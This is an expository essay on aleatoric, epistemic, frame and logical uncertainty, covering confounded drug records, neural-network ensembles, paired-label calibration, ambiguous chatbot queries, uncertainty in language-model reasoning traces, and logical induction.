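Medicine has a version of the hidden bit. Suppose hospital records show that half of all patients took a drug, and that 82% of those who took it recovered, compared with 18% of those who did not.

The drug may work, raising the chance of recovery from 18% to 82%. Or it may do nothing. Perhaps half of all patients are robust, and 90% of robust patients recover with or without the drug, compared with 10% of frail ones. If 90% of the robust patients and 10% of the frail ones chose to take it, then 82% of those who took it would recover (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and 18% of the rest.

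Both explanations predict the same records, so a million more would not change the odds between them. A randomised trial, which assigns the drug by lot, would quickly distinguish them. With 50 patients in each group, the doctors should expect about 41 recoveries with the drug and 9 without it if the drug works, and about 25 in each group if it doesn't.

A doctor who finds the explanations equally likely has 0.085 bits of epistemic uncertainty about whether a patient given the drug will recover, and more records of the same kind will never reduce that figure. It is small because recovery is hard to predict under either explanation, but whether the drug is worth taking depends entirely on which explanation is correct.

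*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) proves that whenever some people did not receive a treatment, records of what happened cannot uniquely determine what the treatment would do if everyone received it. The records don't show what would have happened to the untreated people if they had been treated, so two theories can fit every record and still predict different outcomes for them.

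In *Statistics in the Age of AI*, Sosa and Betancourt (2026) prove a broader version. If two states of the world produce the same distribution of data but require different answers, no method is guaranteed to converge on the right answer in both, because it would have to converge on two different answers from the same data. This holds however much computing power is available, so it applies to any AI system. They write that a new study design, stronger assumptions, outside evidence or a different question can help. Failing those, a statistician can report the whole range of answers that the data allow.

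Of every 100 patients, 50 took the drug and 41 of them recovered. The other 50 did not take it and 9 of them recovered. If everyone had taken it, those 41 would still have recovered, and anywhere from none to all of the other 50 might have too, for a total of 41 to 91 recoveries. If nobody had taken it, the same reasoning gives 9 to 59. The drug's effect could therefore be anything from 18 fewer recoveries per 100 patients to 82 more.

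The records have narrowed the range of possible effects, which would otherwise run from 100 fewer to 100 more. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) makes this point in Bayesian terms: data can change beliefs about an effect even when they cannot determine it. A restrictive enough prior can close the remaining gap, but the answer then depends on that assumption as well as the data.

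In practice doctors have both too few records and records of the wrong kind. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate these two problems when the causal links between the variables are known but some common causes are hidden. The method calculates the range of possible effects under each distribution that is reasonably compatible with the records so far. Effects that lie inside all of these ranges will probably remain possible however many more records are collected, while further records might rule out effects that lie inside only some of them.

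With 250 patients, each end of the drug's range is uncertain by about 5 percentage points. More records might rule out effects between −23 and −13 points, or between +77 and +87, but they will probably never rule out anything from −13 to +77. Since this interval includes both harm and benefit, the doctors can stop collecting records and run a trial, or start measuring how robust their patients are.

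Observational data can settle some causal questions. *Local Covariate Selection for Average Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) gives rules for recognising, under standard assumptions, when the pattern of dependence among variables shows that an effect exists and when it shows that there is none. It also proves that in all other cases the pattern is not enough to determine whether there is an effect.

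Experiments can also leave causal questions unanswered. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) describes two models of a system with two switches. In one model the output needs both switches on, and in the other it needs only the second. In the undisturbed system, the second switch never comes on without the first. The models make the same predictions for the undisturbed system and for every experiment that sets one switch. Their predictions differ only when an experimenter forces the first switch off and the second on at the same time.

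### Hypotheses that nobody listed

The doctors know both explanations of their records, and the learner at A knows that J exists. They are uncertain about which of the possibilities they know of is true, but there may also be possibilities they haven't thought of.

Philosophers often illustrate this with a turkey. Suppose a farmer has fed it on each of 300 mornings and will kill it tomorrow, the day before the holiday. If the turkey reasons like the bettor with the bent coin, treating every rate of feeding as equally credible at first, it now assigns a 99.7% chance to being fed tomorrow. By the standard formula, its epistemic uncertainty is 0.002 bits.

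The formula gave no weight to the hypothesis that the farmer was fattening the turkey for the holiday, because the turkey had not considered it. The 300 feedings fitted that hypothesis just as well. If the turkey had considered it, its uncertainty would have been mechanism-reducible, and it could have looked for a different kind of evidence, such as the date.

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, calls the choice of variables, categories and models a "frame". He treats doubt about the frame as a third kind of uncertainty, besides aleatoric and epistemic. Other fields call it model-structure, deep or Knightian uncertainty. Analysts calculate error bars within the frame, so whatever lies outside it does not widen them.

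*A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car at a fork in the road. Suppose half of the drivers in its training data steer 10 degrees left and half steer 10 degrees right, but the car's model assumes that steering angles follow a single bell curve. The best-fitting curve is centred on zero, which sends the car straight between the two lanes. Increasing the number of drivers from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the estimated centre from 1 degree to 0.1, but the car still goes between the lanes.

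Researchers disagree about what to call this error. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count it as epistemic, but say that most methods ignore it because it is hard to quantify. Kato and colleagues found that some authors include it in epistemic uncertainty and others leave it out. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes a school of thought that would call it aleatoric, because no amount of data removes it while the type of model stays fixed.

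Fauriat argues that no formal procedure can certify a frame, because the procedure would check only a finite list of possibilities. Data can still expose a bad frame. Anyone who plots the steering angles will see two humps instead of one, and can replace the model without observing another driver. However, the learner needs more data to choose among a wider set of models, just as it does when variables are added.

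An agent can also reserve some probability, say 5%, for "none of the above". To update that figure by Bayes' rule, it would need the probability of its data under "none of the above", which it cannot calculate because the label doesn't describe any particular world. It can still raise the figure informally when everything on its list fits the data badly, as the bell curve does at the fork. The turkey had no such reason to raise it, because its hypothesis had fitted every morning so far.

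## Whether a trained model can tell the two kinds apart

The bettor with a bent coin could toss it again to learn more. A neural network in training usually gets only one outcome for each case, like a single toss of each coin. Its training data might be thousands of X-rays, no two alike, each with one doctor's verdict on whether the bone needs a cast. From these it learns to give a probability that a doctor would recommend a cast for a new X-ray.

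In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) consider a group of scans to which such a network gives 50%. Every scan might be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly over each one, in which case the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. Or half the scans might clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the network unable to tell them apart, in which case the uncertainty is entirely epistemic.

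Half of the labels are "cast" in both situations, so the labels look the same. Most networks train to minimise log-loss, which is the average surprise of the correct labels, and a prediction of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit per scan in either situation. Checking the network's calibration doesn't help, because half of the scans it gives 50% are labelled "cast" in both.

A better network might find a detail that separates the clear cases, which would bring its loss below 1 bit. If the loss doesn't fall, there may be no such detail, or the network may have missed it. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers rarely know the entropy of the process they are modelling, so they can't tell how much further the loss could fall. It cites a 2020 result by Barber that, without assumptions about the true probabilities, data with only one answer per input cannot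 in general show how close a model's probabilities are to them.

### Reading uncertainty from an ensemble

The usual workaround is to train an ensemble of networks on the same data and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. The networks share a design but start from different random parameters and see the examples in different orders. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares an ensemble's aleatoric uncertainty to several doctors all being too unsure to make a diagnosis, and its epistemic uncertainty to doctors contradicting one another.

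The networks in an ensemble should learn to give similar answers where data are plentiful, but their different random starting points should leave them with different answers where data are sparse. In practice, the networks do tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, and many researchers treat ensembles as the default method.

But nothing ensures that the networks disagree by the right amount. Heiss and colleagues list training choices that affect how much they disagree, including the learning rate, the batch size and the scale of the starting parameters. Experts differ on whether to train each network on its own random resample of the data, which increases disagreement, or on all the data, which probably reduces it. People usually make these choices to improve accuracy and accept whatever disagreement results.

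Young proves that at two opposite extremes the disagreement doesn't depend on the epistemic uncertainty. One proof uses the noisy version of the hidden bit, in which a learner who has readings only from place A must predict a reading at place B, and 0.531 of its 1 bit of uncertainty is epistemic. Suppose several networks train on many simulated rounds of this task, each with a newly tossed hidden bit. The readings at A are useless for predicting the reading at B, so the prediction with the lowest average loss is 50%, and every network that trains for long enough converges on it. Their disagreement falls to zero, although the epistemic uncertainty is still 0.531 bits.

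An ensemble that represented this ignorance correctly would have half its networks giving 10% and the other half 90%. Each of those networks would have an average loss of 1.737 bits, compared with 1 bit for a network that gives 50%, so training on log-loss eliminates them. In Young's experiment, ensembles of eight small networks started with an estimated epistemic uncertainty of 0.333 bits. After 3,000 times as much training, the estimate was 0.0005 bits. The correct figure was 0.531 bits throughout.

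At the other extreme, a model has more adjustable parameters than its data can determine. For example, if a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and x₂ is zero in every training example, training never changes w₂, so each copy of the model keeps its random starting value. On a new input where x₂ is 1, the copies' predictions differ by exactly as much as their starting values of w₂ did. Spreading those starting values ten times more widely makes the variance of the predictions a hundred times larger, even though the data are the same.

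The variance is correct only if the programmer spread the starting values as widely as the prior for w₂. Young tested the general formula on linear models with 60 parameters and 20 training examples. The disagreement among 256 copies matched the formula's prediction with a median error of 1.9%.

These are deliberately simple cases, and Young places working ensembles somewhere between them. Disagreement among an ensemble's networks may still be a useful warning sign, but its size isn't guaranteed to reflect how much they have left to learn.

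Heiss and colleagues try to correct the size of the uncertainty estimates after training, using two constants. One makes every network more or less confident. The other stretches or shrinks the gaps between the networks' predictions, measured in log-odds. If two networks give 73% and 95%, tripling the gap moves their predictions to 27% and 99%, and the ensemble's average drops from 84% to 63%. If both networks give 88%, the second constant has no effect. They choose the pair of constants that gives the lowest log-loss on held-out data.

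On text-classification tasks, this reduced the log-loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing corrections. With this method, ensembles of five networks sometimes beat ensembles of up to 50 that had only the usual one-constant correction. But the log-loss depends only on the ensemble's averaged prediction, so it doesn't directly test whether the method has split the uncertainty correctly. The method also cannot help the networks that all give 50% at place B, because a gap of zero is still zero when tripled.

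An ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic estimates may carry the same information. *Position* reports tests by Mucsányi and colleagues of many methods, including ensembles, in which the two estimates ranked inputs in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The two were also about equally good at spotting unfamiliar images and at predicting where human labellers would disagree.

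### Is "heads or tails every time" a lot of ignorance or a little?

Even with better estimates, researchers would still disagree about what to estimate. *Position* lists seven schools of thought on aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and shows that some give opposite answers about the same coin.

A bettor who knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and thinks the two equally likely, has 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty under the mutual-information formula, the maximum for a coin toss. The formula gives only 0.279 bits to the most ignorant bettor, who finds every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" equally credible. Wimmer and colleagues criticised the entropy-based measures in 2023 and proposed axioms that a measure should satisfy. Under these axioms, *Position* explains, epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the number of possible descriptions shrinks, so the first bettor, who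 has ruled out every bias except two, has almost none left.

Each side is measuring something real. The bettor with two possibilities can predict perfectly after one toss. The bettor who finds every bias credible would need hundreds of tosses to estimate the bias to within a few percentage points, and even if he knew it exactly, he would still have an average of 0.721 bits of uncertainty about the next toss. Mutual information measures how much a full description of the coin would improve the next prediction, which is what matters when placing a bet. The number of remaining descriptions is a better measure of how far the bettor is from having one.

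Another school defines epistemic uncertainty by how far an input lies from the training data. Under that definition, each bettor's figure depends on how many similar coins he has seen, so it can't be derived from his beliefs about the coin. The definition also works poorly for the X-rays, because a scan of a clearly broken bone can look just like the training data even when the network can't classify it.

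*Position* concludes that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are still useful for conveying a rough idea, but recommends that researchers who use them state which definition they mean and what they want the estimate for.

### Asking a second doctor

Getting a second, independent verdict on each scan solves the puzzle about the X-rays. Two doctors will disagree about an ambiguous scan half the time, like two tosses of a fair coin, but they will never disagree about a clear one. The table shows the pairs of verdicts we would expect for scans that all get 50% from the network.

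| Scans in the group | Both say cast | Both say no cast | Doctors disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Half clearly need a cast, half clearly don't | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% of doctors say cast for half, 10% for the other half | 41% | 41% | 18% |

If a fraction p of doctors would say "cast" for a given scan, two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Write m for the average of p over a group of scans. Then:

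variance of p = m(1 − m) − (disagreement rate) / 2

For the ambiguous scans this gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the network has nothing left to learn about them. For the clear scans it gives 0.25, the maximum. For the scans in the bottom row it gives 0.16, the same as the squared error from leaving the gene out of the disease model. The doctors needed to know about the gene to calculate that error, but this calculation doesn't require anyone to know what distinguishes the two halves of the group.

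The second verdict has to come from another doctor. Sampling the network twice doesn't help, because two samples from a 50% prediction differ half the time whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic.

Johnson and colleagues build this idea into training. Their network predicts one person's answer to a question, then predicts a second person's answer after seeing the first. They call this cheating, by analogy with a student who looks at a neighbour's paper, which doesn't help if the student already knows the answer. Similarly, seeing one toss of a coin that is known to be fair doesn't change the forecast for the next toss. With the coin from the drawer, which lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, one head raises the chance of another from 50% to 68%. Multiplying that rise of 0.18 by the original 0.5 gives 0.09, which is the variance of the two possible biases.

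Johnson and colleagues prove that this always works if the network is calibrated on pairs of answers. They tested it on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. They also ran a harder version, in which they scrambled the middle of each picture and added extra categories. The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with the actual error.

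| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, assuming each picture has a single right label | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Paired answers, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Paired answers, network designed for better uncertainty estimates | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

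The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its estimate didn't change. The ensemble had trained on the same pairs of labels, split into separate examples.

Johnson and colleagues also applied the method to language. They trained a small language model, with 19 million parameters, to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with a randomly chosen true statement. The model may assign a statement a low probability because there are many true things to say, or because it has not learned the digit. To distinguish these cases, they divided the statement's probability by the probability the model assigns it after seeing someone else give the same statement.

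Suppose there are ten equally common true statements about a digit. Each has a probability of 10%, and seeing one of them leaves it at 10%, so the ratio of the probability before to the probability after is 1. Now suppose that people always name the digit, and the model cannot tell which digit it is. Each digit starts at 10% and rises to 100% when somebody else names it, so the ratio is 0.1. For a calibrated model, the chance that a statement is false is at most 1 minus this ratio on average. In the second case that limit is 90%, which is the error rate of a blind guess.

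They sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was generally slightly below the limit, and filtering by the ratio let the model give more answers with fewer falsehoods than other common filters did. But the training was imperfect. Some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few exceeded 10,000, mostly when the sampled statement was garbled.

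### How many answers are enough

Two answers per scan give the variance of p, but not its whole distribution. Suppose that in one group of scans, 30% of doctors would say "cast" for half the scans and 70% would for the other half. In a second group, doctors would split evenly on 84% of the scans, all say a cast is needed on 8%, and all say it isn't on the other 8%. Pairs of doctors disagree 42% of the time in both groups, but the average entropy is 0.881 bits in the first and 0.840 in the second. Three answers per scan would not distinguish the groups either. With four, all the doctors agree on 24.8% of the scans in the first group and 26.5% in the second.

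Ahdritz and colleagues work out the general case. Their predictor gives a mixture of probabilities instead of a single one, such as "half of scans like this have a probability of 0% and half have a probability of 100%". They call the predictor higher-order calibrated if, among all the scans that get the same mixture, the true probabilities match that mixture. They prove that the aleatoric estimate of such a predictor equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over those scans, and that its epistemic estimate equals the actual spread of the true probabilities. The proof makes no assumptions about how the data are generated.

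One can build such a predictor from an ordinary calibrated model by grouping inputs by the model's predictions and using several answers per input to estimate the mixture in each group. With k answers per input, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with k. Two answers are enough if one measures uncertainty by variance instead of entropy. Researchers can use the same method to check any ensemble's disagreement instead of trusting it.

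The guarantee covers averages over a group of inputs and holds only if the answers are independent. If the second doctor has read the first one's notes, the two will agree too often, and an ambiguous scan will look clear. Doctors who share a mistaken belief will also agree, and the method won't detect the mistake because it measures only how much their answers vary.

Sometimes a second answer doesn't exist. Crowdsourcing companies can show a picture to many people, and an engineer training a small model to copy a large one can query the large one repeatedly. But each patient has only one outcome. Ahdritz and colleagues say that this limitation is inherent in the problem, because without repeated answers no method can distinguish ambiguous cases from clear ones that the predictor confuses. Paired answers don't help the learner at place A either, because readings there disagree half the time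 whatever the hidden bit is. Pairs from place B would already include the reading that the learner lacks.

### Vague questions

*Position* gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, though the release date depends on the country. It cites Min and colleagues' finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of real Google searches have ambiguities like this.

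Suppose there are two release dates, each correct for half of the people who type those words. The best possible model of the answers would give each date a 50% probability. If two experts each answered for a randomly chosen user, their dates would differ half the time. The uncertainty is therefore pure chance by the test of paired answers, and more training data would not reduce it, but the chatbot can remove the full bit of uncertainty by asking "Which country?"

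The country is a missing variable, as the gene was for the doctors. *Position* notes that the uncertainty is aleatoric given only the conversation so far, but epistemic once we include the questions the chatbot could still ask.

For a chatbot designer, whether a clarifying question is worth asking matters more than whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. *Position* suggests estimating how much information the answer would give. The answer to "Which country?" gives 1 bit if two countries are equally likely, and nothing if the user mentioned living in Canada two messages ago. A chatbot trained on recorded conversations may ask anyway, because people in those conversations did. Each question can also annoy the user, and some users won't know the answer.

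Early chatbots were bad at noticing when a question left out information they needed. In tests by Zhang and colleagues that *Position* cites, the best model, a version of GPT-3.5, recognised ambiguous questions 57% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. Human judges found only 53% of the follow-up questions helpful. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

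### Two kinds of uncertainty along a chain of reasoning

Many language models now write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) estimated both kinds of uncertainty at every token (a word or part of a word) in such traces. They tested five small models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on school-level maths problems and short logic puzzles.

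Training several copies of a language model is expensive, so they estimated both kinds of uncertainty from one copy. For aleatoric uncertainty, they used the entropy of the next token and also p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model chose. For epistemic uncertainty, they calculated how sharply p would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. They reasoned that small parameter changes should barely affect a prediction that the training data support well. They also took these measurements for the model's eventual answer.

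They then summarised how each measure changed over a trace by its early, middle and late averages, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A simple classifier used these summaries to predict whether the final answer was right. Its score was how often it ranked a correct trace above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the maths problems it scored between 0.73 and 0.81, depending on the model, and it could reach 0.80 from the first 300 tokens alone. On the logic puzzles it ranged from 0.52, hardly better than guessing, to 0.80.

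The aleatoric measures were higher in incorrect traces than in correct ones, and so was the epistemic measure for individual steps. But the epistemic measure for the final answer was lower. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the models were taking poorly supported steps towards a wrong answer that resembled something common in their training data. The paper is inconsistent about whether uncertainty falls faster in correct or incorrect traces.

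In one example, a model was asked how much more likely one event with a die was than another. It correctly calculated the chances as 50% and 25%, and its reasoning included both their difference and their ratio as possible answers. It chose the ratio, 200%, while the answer key gave the difference, 25%. An uncertainty measure peaked at that choice, at about 2.4 times its average over the surrounding 200 tokens. The problem's wording allows both readings, so the peak may have reflected an ambiguous question more than a gap in the model's knowledge.

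These measures can help predict mistakes, but that is weaker evidence than the tests with paired answers, where researchers could compare the estimates with known errors. Nobody knows the true split between the two kinds of uncertainty for a token in the middle of a maths problem. Grünefeld and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on approximations they cannot strictly verify. The entropy of the next token includes trivial choices of wording as well as doubt about unfinished sums. On average it falls over a trace, even though the model receives no new data.

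## Uncertainty that calculation alone can remove

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts or rules already known. A person or a language model has this uncertainty about the answer to a sum before working it out.

The British statistician I. J. Good illustrated this kind of uncertainty with the digits of pi. Someone who has not calculated the millionth digit should be willing to bet on a 7 as if its probability were 0.1. The definition of pi determines every digit, so chance plays no part and the bettor needs no further facts about the world. In 1973 Jean Guilloud and Martine Bouyer used a computer to calculate the first million decimals in about a day, and found that the millionth is a 1.

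A bet on 7 would have lost, but odds of nine to one were sound. Of the first million decimal digits of pi, 99,800 are sevens, so a gambler who bet a dollar on 7 at every position at those odds would have lost $2,000, or a fifth of a cent per bet.

### The conflict with probability theory

Giving a 7 a probability of 0.1 nevertheless breaks the rules of probability. If A cannot be true while B is false, then A implies B, and the rules require B to be at least as probable as A. The millionth digit of pi could not have been anything but a 1, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses another digit of pi to show that a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the right digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Since "1 + 1 = 2" has probability 1, the right digit must too, and the other nine must have probability 0.

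An agent that obeyed the rules would therefore be certain of every logical consequence of what it knows. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and no person or computer has it.

The usual argument for the rules, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and de Finetti, is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose. A bookmaker who has calculated that the digit is not a 7 can charge Good's bettor ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is, and is certain to keep the ten cents. But a bookmaker who has peeked at a coin under someone's hand can profit in the same way, and nobody would call the customer irrational for giving heads a probability of one half.

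Good suggested a fix in his 1950 book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*: an agent has to treat B as at least as probable as A only once she has seen that A implies B. The bettor may therefore assign a probability of 0.1 to a 7 until she does the calculation, and must assign it 0 afterwards.

Garrabrant and colleagues object that repairs of this kind do not specify what the probability should be before the calculation. A bettor who assigned a probability of 0.9 to a 7 for no reason would not break Good's rule either.

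### Chess and the cost of analysis

I. J. Good, who wrote about computer chess, used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that reasoning alone can change. Chess players often rely on such probabilities. Both players can see the whole board and know all the rules, and every position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play on both sides. The players usually can't tell which, so they estimate, and revise their estimates as they analyze further.

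Suppose a chess player is considering a queen sacrifice to which her opponent has four possible replies. The sacrifice wins if all four fail and loses if any works. From experience, she thinks each reply has a 70% chance of failing, independently of the others, so she gives the sacrifice a 0.7⁴, or 24%, chance of winning. She then works through the replies one at a time, without moving a piece or learning anything new about her opponent. If the first reply fails, her estimate rises to 34%, then to 49%, 70% and 100% if the others fail too. If she finds a reply that works, it drops to zero.

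She cannot expect the analysis to raise or lower her probability on average. Before she looks at the first reply, her probability has a 70% chance of rising to 34.3% and a 30% chance of falling to zero, which averages 24%. If she expected further thought to make her more optimistic on average, she should already be more optimistic.

Good stressed that analysis also uses up time on the player's clock. Suppose a quiet alternative gives the player a 50% chance of winning. Without any analysis, she should play the quiet move. If she analyses the sacrifice fully, there is a 24% chance that she will find it works and win, and otherwise she can play the quiet move. Her overall chance of winning is then 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.5, or 62%. The analysis is worth 12 percentage points, just as the gene test was worth $1,500 per patient, and she should do it only if losing the time will reduce her chance of winning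 by less than that later in the game.

Standard decision theory does not account for this trade-off. In 1967 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, complained that his theory would require someone betting on a remote digit of pi to calculate it first, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He asked for an extension that allowed for the time and effort that thinking takes.

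The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He pointed out that a person can know A, and know that A implies B, without having concluded B. He proposed keeping the rules of probability but applying them to what is possible as far as the person knows, instead of what is logically possible. On that view, "the millionth digit is a 7" remains a possibility for anyone who has not ruled it out.

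Hacking distinguished between a person who knows a method for finding the answer but considers it too much work and a person who knows no method. Someone who wants the millionth digit of pi knows how to get it, and can weigh the work of calculating it against what is at stake, as the chess player did.

There is no known method for settling Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has found a proof that covers all even numbers. Mathematicians don't know how much thinking it would take to settle the conjecture, or whether any amount would be enough.

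Someone who cannot yet prove a conjecture can still have evidence about it. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Garrabrant and colleagues report that this result tempted them to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, but they knew of no rule for how much more. Long runs of confirmed cases can mislead. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, up to any limit, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors. This is true for every limit from 2 to 906,150,256 but false for 906,150,257.

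### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed logical induction as a partial answer to the question that Good's repair left open. Logical induction sets a standard for the probabilities an agent gives to mathematical statements before it has a proof.

"Logical Induction" treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The agent issues new prices every day, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven statements.

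The market's traders are computer programs that buy and sell at the agent's prices. Each trader's running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses do not. A value or loss is possible if it would result from some way of marking the unsettled statements true or false that fits what the theorem prover has proved so far. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader can exploit it.

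Suppose on each day n the agent prices "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader can sell one share, wait for the theorem prover to reach that digit, and then sell another. It collects 30 cents each time and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. After 1,000 sales it has made about $200, and it can continue forever. So the price can't stay at 30 cents. It can't stay at 5 cents either, because a trader could profit by buying. If nobody can efficiently predict late digits of pi, the price settles near 10 cents, in agreement with Good. If the digits had an easily computed pattern, some trader would profit from it until the prices reflected it.

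A shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), states the main theorem, which is that for any theorem prover, some computable procedure for setting prices satisfies the criterion. It also describes the criterion's consequences.

As a result, every price settles on a final value. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever. The final prices obey all the rules of probability, so the agent approaches logical omniscience about whatever the theorem prover can prove, but reaches it only in the limit of infinite time. Statements that the axioms can neither prove nor refute end up with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

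The prices can also become accurate before the theorem prover confirms a statement. Suppose a fast program prints one true statement a day, each with a longer proof than the last. As n grows, the price on day n of that day's statement approaches $1, even if the theorem prover needs centuries to confirm it. If these prices kept falling below, say, 90 cents, a trader could buy each time, wait for the proofs, and make at least 10 cents on each statement.

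Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan produced formulas, often without proof, and Hardy tried to verify them. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before proving it.

The agent also satisfies a version of the chess player's rule. The probability it assigns to a claim today approaches the probability it expects to assign on a given later day, so it doesn't expect more thinking to shift its beliefs in a particular direction.

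The agent's beliefs about itself avoid some familiar paradoxes. Consider the statement "today's price of this statement is below 80 cents". If the price is 50 cents, the statement is true and a share in it pays a dollar, so the price is too low. If the price is 90 cents, the statement is false and the price is too high. The agent's prices converge on 80 cents over a sequence of such statements, one for each day.

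### Why nobody runs it

The proof that suitable prices exist also gives a way to find them. For a single trader, the goal is a set of prices at which it has no profitable trade. If the price of whatever the trader would buy were raised, and the price of whatever it would sell were lowered, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that some set of prices would not change. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain.

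The procedure finds a close approximation, which limits the trader's gain to 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader therefore gains less than a dollar in total.

The procedure deals with every trader at once by combining them into one, adding another trader from the list each day. It keeps each trader within a budget and gives each one half the weight of the one before. If any of them could make unlimited profits, so could the combination, but the prices keep the combination's profit below a dollar.

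The procedure finds the approximate prices by brute force, testing possible sets of prices one by one until one works. With only 100 statements and prices in whole cents, there would be about 10²⁰⁰ sets to try, and the required precision increases every day.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is slow and doesn't provide a way to choose which questions are worth thinking about, the same problem that Savage and the chess player faced. Most of its guarantees also apply only in the long run. An agent could set absurd prices for the first million days and still satisfy the criterion, because a trader could make only finite profits from those days.

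Logical induction shows that an agent with limited computing power can have probabilities for unproved statements that are sensible in a precise sense, and that these probabilities can improve without any new observation of the world. It doesn't provide the probability that a mathematician should give Goldbach's conjecture today.

### Which kind of uncertainty is it?

A sealed machine has a light on the front and runs a known program. In one version, the program turns the light on if a hidden coin landed heads, and in another, if the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. An observer who has neither seen the coin nor calculated the digit gives the light a 50% chance of being on in either version. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar machine to contrast uncertainty about the world, which looking at the coin removes, with logical uncertainty, which calculation removes.

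The program could also combine the coin and the digit, turning the light on if the coin is heads and the digit is even, or the coin is tails and the digit is odd. The table shows the uncertainty about the light in bits. The second column is for the ideal agent that the standard formula assumes, and the others are for a real observer.

| What controls the light | Ideal agent | Real observer | After looking at the coin | After calculating the digit | After both |
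|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The digit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The two combined | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the bottom row, an observer who only looks at the coin or only calculates the digit makes no progress. Many practical problems are similar. For example, an engineer may need both a measurement and a long simulation to know whether a bridge will hold.

The middle row shows why the standard decomposition leaves out logical uncertainty. The uncertainty isn't aleatoric, because the digit does not vary. It should be epistemic, since the observer is ignorant of something, but she already has the true description of the machine, including the program and the definition of pi. The formula therefore gives zero bits of either kind, even though she can only guess the digit.

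*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of rational agents, describes the same gap on the scale of the universe. An agent might know the exact laws of physics and the exact initial state of the world but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. It would have the same information as Laplace's imagined intelligence, but not its unlimited power to calculate.

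One way to keep using the formula is to treat the digit as an unknown fact about the world, with ten equally likely values. The bettor then has log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of epistemic uncertainty about the millionth digit, and calculating the digit removes them, just as looking it up in a reference book would. This works for a single digit, but it requires pretending that the bettor does not know the definition of pi.

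Calculating the digit differs from observing how a hidden coin landed, even when a computer does the calculation. Someone who reads the digit off a screen could describe her uncertainty as being about what the screen will show, and so argue that calculation is a kind of observation. But she could have worked out the same digit in a locked room with enough paper and time, whereas no amount of work there would tell her how the coin landed.

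It makes sense to count logical uncertainty separately from Young's aleatoric, sample-reducible and mechanism-reducible parts when predicting what an agent could achieve by thinking harder. More samples or new data sources may reveal the answer to a logical question, but the agent can also work it out without them.

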